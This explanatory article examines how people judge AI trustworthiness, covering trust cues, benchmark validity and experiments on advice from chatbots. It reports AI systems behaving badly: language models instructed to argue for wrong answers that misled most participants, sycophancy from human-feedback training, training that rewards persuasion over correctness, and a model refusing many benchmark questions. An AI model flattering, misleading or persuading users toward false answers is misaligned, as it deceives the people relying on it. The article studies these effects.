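# Apparent and verified trustworthiness of AI systems

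## What is the difference between seeming trustworthy and being shown to be trustworthy?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy to the extent that it has the qualities a person needs from it for a given task and setting, such as accuracy, safety, fairness and respect for privacy. Hardly anyone can observe these qualities directly, so people rely on signs such as a fluent answer, a test score, a familiar logo or a colleague's good opinion. People may see all of these signs in a system that nobody has shown to be dependable, or none of them in one that is dependable.

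Suppose a program sorts photographs of moles into harmless ones and melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. It looks dependable because it answers within a second and its manual reports an accuracy above 90%. But that figure may come mostly from photographs of light skin, and perhaps nobody has counted the program's mistakes on dark skin. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier of this kind that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both want at least 90% accuracy, the program is good enough only for the first.

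### Trust, reliance and three kinds of trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, which psychologists most often define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you. This definition comes from a 1995 model of trust within organisations. Reliance requires less, because you only have to act on the expectation that something will happen, without needing a good opinion of anyone. In an example from *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), Stan plans a burglary for Monday and relies on Jane to keep to her usual pattern, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her.

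Trust does not reliably predict use either. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because the risk seemed high. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Sales and download figures are therefore poor evidence that people trust a product, and even weaker evidence that it is trustworthy.

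Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, and the word has three senses. *Actual trustworthiness* is how far a system has the qualities a person needs from it for the task at hand. *Perceived trustworthiness* is that person's estimate of those qualities, based on whatever signals reach them. *Verified trustworthiness* is the part of actual trustworthiness supported by evidence that others can check.

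Verification yields only an estimate of actual trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues compare actual trustworthiness to intelligence or extraversion, which psychologists can infer from tests and behaviour but cannot observe directly. A tester sees only a sample of cases. If the mole program errs on 50 photographs out of 1,000, its accuracy is 95%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points, and that range holds only for patients who resemble those in the photographs. The tester also has to choose which qualities to measure, and there is no agreed formula for combining accuracy, fairness and privacy into one score. Test results can also become outdated. A program that recognises viruses loses accuracy as the viruses mutate, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest an expiry date for some performance figures. The estimate can be too low as well as too high, since a badly chosen test can make a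 good system look poor.

Actual trustworthiness also varies with the user. A novice who does much better with a diagnostic program than without it might accept 85% accuracy, while an expert would want 95%. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, people can raise a system's actual trustworthiness just by lowering their standards. This is a problem because a patient who has never thought about skin tone still needs a classifier that works on her own skin. Defining actual trustworthiness by what people need, rather than what they ask for, avoids the problem.

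### How people reach a judgement

The same paper sets out the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how people form an opinion of a system from its actual qualities. The model adapts older psychological work on how people judge one another's personalities. Its central term is *cue*, or credibility signal, which means anything observable that people take as evidence of trustworthiness. A judgement is accurate only if four conditions hold, two concerning the system and two concerning the person.

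- **Relevance.** The cue has to vary with the quality in question. Measured performance on the task does. A human-like manner does not, because a designer can give one to any system, good or bad.
- **Availability.** The person must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the training data matters a great deal, and users usually have no access to it.
- **Detection.** The person has to notice the cue. A hurried doctor may never click the faint link that leads to the test results.
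- **Utilisation.** The person has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people tend to weigh a few experiences of their own more heavily than large-scale testing, and a confident tone can sway them too.

A failure at any of these points is enough to spoil the judgement. The model is a conceptual proposal, not an experimental result. It does not settle how people combine several cues, but it raises the possibility that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can shift an opinion sharply.

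People also learn from each other's assessments of a system. In the model, evidence directly from the system is a primary cue, and evidence from someone else's assessment is a secondary cue. Secondary cues save effort, and few buyers could test a medical program themselves. But these cues also reflect the assessor's standards, which the next person may not share or even know.

An invented example shows how a hospital buying a program to check moles for melanoma could be misled. The vendor tests the program on 10,000 photographs, 9,000 of light skin and 1,000 of dark skin. It gets 8,550 of the first group right (95%) and 800 of the second (80%), so its overall accuracy is 93.5%. The vendor publishes only the overall figure, leaving out the accuracy for each skin tone and the share of real melanomas that the program catches. The second omission could matter even more, because if one in five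 photographs shows a melanoma, a program that labelled every mole on dark skin harmless would also be 80% accurate on that group.

The regulator in this story requires 90% accuracy. It repeats the test on similar photographs, gets a similar result and approves the product. The label shows the buyer only that the product was approved, not how accurate it was or which patients it was tested on. Half of this hospital's patients have dark skin. Nobody has calculated the expected accuracy across all its patients, which is 87.5%, below the regulator's requirement.

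A doctor at the hospital sees the label, hears the management praise the purchase and tries the program on ten patients. It gets all ten right, which has about a 26% chance of happening at 87.5% accuracy, and the doctor stops double-checking. A patient with dark skin can judge the program only by how untroubled the doctor seems, and it is right 80% of the time for patients like her.

Nobody lied in this case; incomplete information was enough to mislead the patient. Deceit can enter such a chain too, as it did when Volkswagen supplied fraudulent emissions data. The patient's confidence was *justified* in Schlicker and colleagues' sense, because she made sensible use of the cues she had, but it was still inaccurate. Advising her to trust more carefully would not address the cause. The vendor's figure, the regulator's label and the management's praise were all based on one kind of photograph,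 though to the doctor they looked like three independent pieces of evidence.

### Four combinations

Perceived and actual trustworthiness can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | Actual trustworthiness high | Actual trustworthiness low |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived trustworthiness high** | Warranted trust: the doctor uses a program that works for these patients | Misplaced trust: the doctor uses a program that fails on half of them |
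| **Perceived trustworthiness low** | Misplaced mistrust: the doctor abandons a good program after one mistake | Warranted distrust: the doctor refuses a program that does not work |

The phrases "misplaced trust" and "misplaced mistrust" come from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who thought both were common (quoted in Ryan, 2020, *In AI We Trust*). Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how well the system performs, so warranted distrust is as much a success as warranted trust.

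One well-known form of misplaced mistrust is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to underrate a system after seeing it fail. If a doctor misjudges one mole in ten and a program misjudges one in twenty, a doctor who drops the program after its first error goes back to making twice as many mistakes. The aversion arises partly because people often expect machines to be nearly perfect. They also give more weight to early errors and lose trust fastest when a machine fails at something they consider easy. It is harder to say how strong the effect is today because, as Everett and colleagues point out, the systems studied a decade ago were very different from the language models people now use.

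Rejecting a system can be sensible rather than a sign of aversion. An expert who does better unaided has good reason to refuse help that a novice should accept. Trust should also depend on the task, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) examines when it is warranted to trust an AI system to do a specific thing. A person may rightly trust a system to summarise a letter but distrust its advice on a dose of medicine.

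Placing a real system in the table requires a measurement of the system, a measurement of the people who judge it, and a way to compare the two. Research rarely provides all three. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the proceedings of two academic conferences on AI ethics, AIES and FAccT, and found 43 papers that dealt substantively with trustworthiness. Of these, 34 reported no explicit verification or validation, meaning no check of the claimed qualities against objective evidence or in real use. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, which mostly record what people think. The search covered only papers containing the word "trustworthiness", so it will have missed technical testing described in other terms. The lack of comparison is a deeper problem than the lack of tests. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account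 of Trustworthiness*, also found few attempts to connect a system's trustworthiness with people's perceptions of it.

Apparent and verified trustworthiness are hard to compare, partly because they have no common scale. Nobody can say which score on a trust questionnaire corresponds to an accuracy of 93.5%. Comparing a single quality is easier. One could ask the hospital's doctors how often they think the program errs, then count its actual errors. Vendors have little reason to pay for such a study. Mehrotra and colleagues observe that a company whose customers overrate its product would have to correct them by publicising its weaknesses, and would lose sales.

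### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers think that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Ryan criticised a European Commission expert group whose 2019 guidelines included the technology itself among the things that should be trustworthy. On Ryan's analysis, to trust someone is to have confidence in them, believe them competent and be vulnerable to what they do. They must also be able to betray you, and you must think that they act out of goodwill or a sense of commitment. An AI system can meet the first three conditions but not the last two. Similarly, a lift that breaks down disappoints its passengers but does not betray them. People can also be reliable without being trustworthy, as when an employer treats women well only because he fears the law.

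Ryan was writing about systems built for single tasks, before general-purpose chatbots were common, but the argument depends on feeling and responsibility, not on how many tasks a system can do. The argument also matters in practice because, if people say the machine broke their trust, the company that built it may escape blame.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, goes further and argues that generative AI does not deserve even the trust we place in objects, at least as a source of information. He grants that it is generally "reliable", meaning only that it is highly likely to be right. But he argues that reliance is appropriate only when the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time, but has a flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump, is reliable in this sense but not safe, and few people would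 trust it. Skydivers carry a second parachute so that they survive if the first one fails.

On this view, knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but does not know it, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does. Generative AI sometimes invents facts and sources, and Pritchard takes this as a sign that accuracy does not ultimately govern its output. It could therefore always easily give a false answer, so someone whose only ground for a belief is a chatbot's answer does not have knowledge, but can gain it by checking the answer independently.

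The argument explains why average accuracy isn't enough to judge a particular answer. A user who reads that a system is 99% accurate still has to decide whether the answer on the screen belongs to the other 1%, and usually can't tell. But the fact that a system sometimes invents things doesn't show that it could easily be wrong in a given case. Errors may cluster in certain kinds of question and be very rare in others, and where they are rare enough, a particular answer might be safe. Researchers would have to measure this for each system and task. Pritchard allows that developers could solve the problem.

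Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that trustworthiness does not require a psychology. On their account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. Some functions come from the designer's intentions, and others come from the history of a type of device. Cancer-detection programs, for example, continue to exist because they find tumours, so any such program has the function of finding tumours. A program that works exactly as designed is still untrustworthy if its design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours, because the function that comes from history overrides the designer's intentions. This account fits ordinary judgement well, but it is less helpful for a new type of product with no history, or for one that survives because it sells and not because it benefits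 the people it affects.

Others keep the word "trust" but apply it to people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Duenser and Douglas (2024), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust" in which we rely on the technology and trust its supplier not to exploit our confidence. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, requires both reliable technology and trustworthy agents around it. Ordinary speech is looser. In one preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say but "I trust the moon" unnatural.

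The mole program needs the same tests under either usage, but the usage affects whom the patient can hold to account. The program has no obligations to her, but the vendor that left out the breakdown, the regulator that approved the product and the hospital that bought it all did. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that developers may have to take some responsibility when trust in a technology seems betrayed. The patient's position also becomes harder, because she now needs evidence about each of these organisations as well as the software, and most of the evidence she gets will come from the organisations themselves.

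## How do polish, confidence and explanations change what people believe?

A polished answer used to be fair evidence that its writer knew the subject. It is hard to write several clear, well-organised pages about something you don't understand, and a person who takes that much trouble over the prose has probably taken some over the content. There were always exceptions, such as fluent frauds and experts who write badly, but readers could judge polish without any effort. Polish is much weaker evidence when the writer is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model can produce polished prose on any subject within seconds, whether or not the content is right.

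Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. They used word statistics to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without a model's help, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

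This does not prove that language models make research worse. Researchers who use them may differ from those who don't, the detection method misses heavily edited text, and long sentences are not necessarily good writing. The data also end in June 2024, before more capable models were released. But an editor who treated elaborate prose as a sign of merit would have misjudged the model-assisted papers in this sample.

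Readers can adapt if they have other evidence to rely on. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines Freelancer, an online marketplace where people apply for short jobs. Once applicants could use AI to write their cover letters, the letters became less informative, and within six months employers were giving more weight to applicants' past work on the platform. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has no similar record to check.

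### From a cue to a judgement

Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) describes MATCH (model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics), a model of how AI systems convey their qualities to users. These qualities are how able the AI model is, how benevolent its makers' intentions are and how soundly it reaches answers. Users get cues about them from the system's output, information about how it works or performs, and the way they interact with it, including the look of the page. Compared with Schlicker and colleagues' model, MATCH places more emphasis on the designers, who choose which cues to display, and on the mental shortcuts users apply to those cues.

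A user can process a cue *systematically*, by examining the content and reasoning about it, or *heuristically*, by applying a rule of thumb. For example, some people assume that machines are more reliable than humans, or that a system that explains itself must be competent. These rules save effort and often work. People rely on them most when they lack the motivation or knowledge to examine the content, and a person who asks a chatbot a question often lacks the knowledge.

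A chatbot's answer may contain little that helps a reader tell whether it is correct. For an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) wrote two answers about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. One gives the correct starting dose of 100 mg twice daily and the other gives 500 mg, but they are otherwise almost identical, and both end by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Each of the 5,151 American adults in the experiment saw one chatbot answer, about labetalol, a houseplant or a physics problem, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63.

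Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if the designer uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the system, and it leads users to a well-calibrated judgement. They also recommend *expensive* cues, which are harder to fake because they take effort or resources to produce, an idea from evolutionary research on how animals signal their strengths. In 2022 they ranked a user-friendly explanation as more expensive than an accuracy figure, but a chatbot can now write an explanation of any answer for almost nothing. Audits and endorsements by other people still take time and effort.

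### Advisers that are wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people recognize a bad adviser after a few conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

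The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

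| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right every time so far | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Participant unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Participant unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. Participant sure, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
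| 4. Participant sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, participants were so unsure about the last question that the researchers expected 40% of them to switch by chance. The third experiment was a harder test of persuasion because its last question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3% of people would switch by chance.

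Feedback taught people in that experiment to tell a good adviser from a bad one, as the 67% and 21% show. But everyone who followed the adviser on that question gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The good adviser misled 67% of people who had received feedback and only 38% of those who hadn't. Feedback had shown people that the adviser was trustworthy, which made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

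Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people, compared with 38% for the good adviser. Only 97 people were in those two groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance and isn't evidence that bad advisers are more persuasive. But the experiment found no sign that people without feedback had learned to distrust the bad adviser.

Participants still rejected some false claims, though they did not become warier of the adviser that made them. In the first conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 88% of its true claims and 54% of its false ones. Across all four experiments, their ability to resist false claims depended on how confident they were beforehand. AI advisers were an estimated 17 percentage points more successful with true claims than with false ones when the listener started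 out 90% confident, and about one point more successful when the listener started out 50% confident.

The adviser's argument made a large difference. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the adviser switched on the last question, compared with 17% of those who got only a one-line message stating its answer. People's opinion of the adviser mattered less than one might expect. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it on the last question. They were also about as likely to attribute its errors to honest mistakes as to instructions to mislead, although the researchers had told it to mislead them.

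In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, who had the same instructions to persuade. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human one 65% of the time. A perfect record raised the AI adviser's success on the last question from 55% to 90%, but made no clear difference for humans. As one explanation, Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to justify even a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. If that explanation is right, a good record helps an adviser only if its arguments also sound competent.

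These human advisers were strangers without credentials. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults rate health advice that supposedly came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but how intuitive the advice sounded mattered about as much as who gave it. They found counterintuitive advice less credible, especially about chest pain, although the researchers treated both versions as accurate. One counterintuitive message told a patient with high cholesterol that full-fat dairy was acceptable if she cut down on carbohydrates. Judging by plausibility can therefore also lead people to reject good advice.

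In the third experiment, the adviser was instructed to argue for a wrong answer, whereas most chatbot errors are inadvertent, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often people are misled by a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the five conversations took place in one session. The first three experiments used students at a single American university. People who had more at stake, or who had used one system for months, might behave differently.

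### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many chatbots show some reasoning along with the answer. This may be a *reasoning trace* (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, or an explanation written afterwards. A later section covers whether a trace reflects how the model really reached its answer. The practical question for a user who can't solve the problem is whether the reasoning shown helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

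Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates and showed them hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers with a different addition: a full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

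| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

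Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's measure of "false trust" (the last column) was highest for people who saw no explanation. People who saw a full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw nothing, and accepted right answers far more often. The gap between these two acceptance rates, a simple measure of how well people discriminate, was practically the same for the full trace as for the two-sided arguments. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

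The last column can mislead because it depends on how many right answers people accept. Suppose two groups each accept 54 of 100 wrong answers, but the first also accepts 60 right answers and the second 75. Wrong answers then make up 47% of what the first group accepts and 42% of what the second accepts, although both groups accepted the same number of wrong answers.

People shown two-sided arguments still accepted wrong answers least often, about seven points less than the answer-only group. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, chance could produce a difference of that size, and the four-point rise for the one-sided explanation is even weaker evidence. The study gives a reason to test two-sided arguments on more people, but it doesn't yet show that they work better than a trace.

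Its results on helpfulness suggest that evaluating explanations by asking users whether they like them can be misleading. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. That was the highest rate for any kind of explanation, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards. People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers, but their judgements were correct only 56% of the time.

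### When training rewards a convincing answer

People also don't always prefer the better of two answers. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of AI-written answers and said which they trusted more. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant documents and covered the topic well. The worse one covered only one aspect of the topic, or came from the model's memory without a source. Workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons.

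In the other 216 comparisons, workers either preferred the worse answer or chose "no difference". The worse answers were incomplete or unsourced, but not necessarily false. Six workers completed every batch of questions, so they supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. In their written comments, workers who favoured the worse answer often said it was clearer or gave more practical suggestions.

Developers use judgements like these to train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This training tends to make the language model more accurate where raters can recognise a correct answer, but otherwise it rewards whatever persuaded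 them.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to hard questions, each pair containing a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. In 20 pairs, they spot the error and choose the correct answer. In the other 80, they judge by presentation and choose the polished answer 60 times. They therefore choose the wrong answer in 60 of the 100 pairs, and training on these choices pushes the model towards polished errors. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the raters do their best.

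Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human feedback made their models better at convincing people that their answers were right, even when people had a few minutes to check each one, but no better at the tasks themselves, reading comprehension and programming. Those models are now old, and developers have since made more use of training on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics with a known answer. This training doesn't depend on a rater's impression, but much of what people ask chatbots can't be marked this way.

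The same kind of training can produce *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If raters prefer answers that agree with or praise them, the reward model learns to score agreement and praise highly. An answer can be convincing without being sycophantic, since it may contradict the user's opinion. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic (a later section covers this). Palod and colleagues suspect that training to satisfy users also made the one-sided explanations in their study so persuasive, but they did not test this.

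More recently, Jones and colleagues collected thousands of conversations between participants and AI advisers. When the adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant would come round to its answer were about two and a half times as high. This correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the agreement, because the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 used flattery in 40% of conversations and the newer GPT-5 in only 8%. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. These figures suggest that a model that flatters less isn't necessarily less misleading, though they don't describe either model's everyday behaviour, because both were following instructions to persuade.

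### What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

A warning or other aid improves people's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If a warning makes people reject ten more of every hundred wrong answers and ten more of every hundred right ones, it has made them warier without improving their judgement. Many aids do not widen the gap. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues tried several interventions that reduced over-reliance but did not improve people's ability to rely on the model at the right times.

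Confidence signals had a similar weakness in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. They changed how much people trusted the chatbot's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Most participants saw a signal of high or low confidence with the answer, such as a written label or a figure of 85% or 30%. A high-confidence signal raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by about the same margin. The signals had much the same effect whether the answer was right or wrong.

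The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. Labels that tracked accuracy might help people, though an effect of 0.15 points on a five-point scale suggests they would help only modestly. People would also have to interpret the labels in the same way. Of eight people interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Once participants in the experiment learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, but trust fell further when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label.

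Truthful information about an answer's weaknesses did better. Łajewska and Balog showed their workers the same pairs of answers again, this time with notes on the sources or on what each answer left out. Workers trusted the better answer more in 165 of 300 comparisons, up from 84 without the notes. But the notes were blunt. Workers were told, for instance, that an answer "has no traceable origin", and they still failed to favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. The researchers could write accurate notes because they had introduced the weaknesses on purpose, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have to detect its own gaps and report them.

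Links to sources let users do some of this checking themselves. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues add that people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the system, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. Sources can also make an answer seem more credible than it is, because chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent them, and a reader who never opens the link can't tell. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, looking things up elsewhere online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common ways of checking an answer. About 96% of respondents checked at least some of the time, but only 14 people always did. One interviewee said she would click on a source,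 but probably not if she was in a rush.

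## What does a high benchmark score show?

People who can't judge a system's answers themselves can look up its test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare and advertise models, and regulators are starting to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

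SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how a benchmark turns behaviour into a score. Each of its 500 problems is a real issue that someone reported to one of 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model receives the report and the project's code from before developers fixed the issue, and it writes a change to the code. The change is then run against tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the change fixes the issue, while the rest pass on the old code and check whether the change broke anything else. The score is the percentage of problems for which every test passes, so a model that solves 400 problems scores 80%.

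That 80% is a score for a whole set-up, not just a model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, lists the tools, instructions and limits that each model gets on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. After Epoch AI upgraded these in February 2026, the key models it retested scored significantly higher.

Suppose a company reads that a model scored 80% and wonders whether to let it repair payroll software without a programmer checking the result. To get from the score to that decision, the company has to make several assumptions:

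1. The computer marked the answers correctly.
2. The model worked out the answers and had not seen them in training.
3. The score was not a lucky result, or the best of many attempts.
4. The problems are a fair sample of the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
5. Payroll repairs require that skill and little else.
6. The product on sale behaves like the set-up that the developer tested.
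7. The company can afford the errors that remain.

If the 500 problems are a random sample of similar problems, chance alone gives a score of 80% a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. No published score can show how much a payroll error would cost the company.

### Does the test measure what it is supposed to measure?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by separating the concept, the task that stands in for it, the scoring method and the claim researchers make from the result. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the scoring method is an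 exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. A broader claim about "logical reasoning" would need more support.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined the concept they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

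The choice of questions can make a test misleading in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

The review mostly shows what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if they never defended its validity in the paper. The review also left out many benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two experts who independently reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

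Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four that ranked them unreliably because of answer formatting. For the other 48, they correlated the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

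The study adapts two checks from the social sciences. *Convergence* means that tests of the same concept rank models in a similar order. *Discrimination* means that tests of different concepts agree less than tests of the same concept. Two thermometers, for instance, should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a barometer.

| Comparison | Expected if the tests are valid | Result |
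|---|---|---|
| Tests of the same safety concept | Strong agreement | Often weak; the average correlation was 0.29 lower than for tests of the same capability |
| Tests of the same capability and tests of different capabilities | More agreement within a capability | No difference on average, leaving out summarisation |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful | Little agreement, since models can fail at either | Average correlation of −0.42 |
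| Bias tests for the same group, and one bias test applied to different groups | More agreement between tests for the same group | Average correlation 0.72 higher within one test |
| BBQ accuracy with other bias tests, and with reasoning tests | More agreement with bias tests | Average correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning tests |

A model that does well on one bias or refusal test may therefore do badly on another with the same label. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the tests are poor, because safety concepts can have several parts. A model might avoid stereotypes in stories but still favour men when it ranks job applications. But if bias has several parts, a company that publishes one score hasn't shown that its model is unbiased.

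BBQ is a set of questions about social situations, many of which don't include enough information to answer. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported at the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

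The evidence against BBQ is suggestive but not conclusive. Bias tests correlate weakly with one another, so even a good one might have a low average correlation with the rest. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once. They did find the same pattern when they analysed older and newer models separately, so outdated models can't explain it.

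The study extends a 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that many safety benchmarks ranked models much as a general capability score did. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one. A more capable model may also be safer, since it may give safer answers when it understands questions better. But a higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the developer worked on safety in particular.

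Capability can also make a model look worse. In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, race, gender and education. The scoring penalises differences between groups, so a model that has learned more about real inequality may predict larger differences and seem less fair. That knowledge would be a fault in a system that approves loans, but a researcher studying incomes might need it.

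Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks were marked in the same way, by another language model or not, predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same concept. The study also counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, so its score underestimates the model's knowledge.

### Memorised answers and faulty marking

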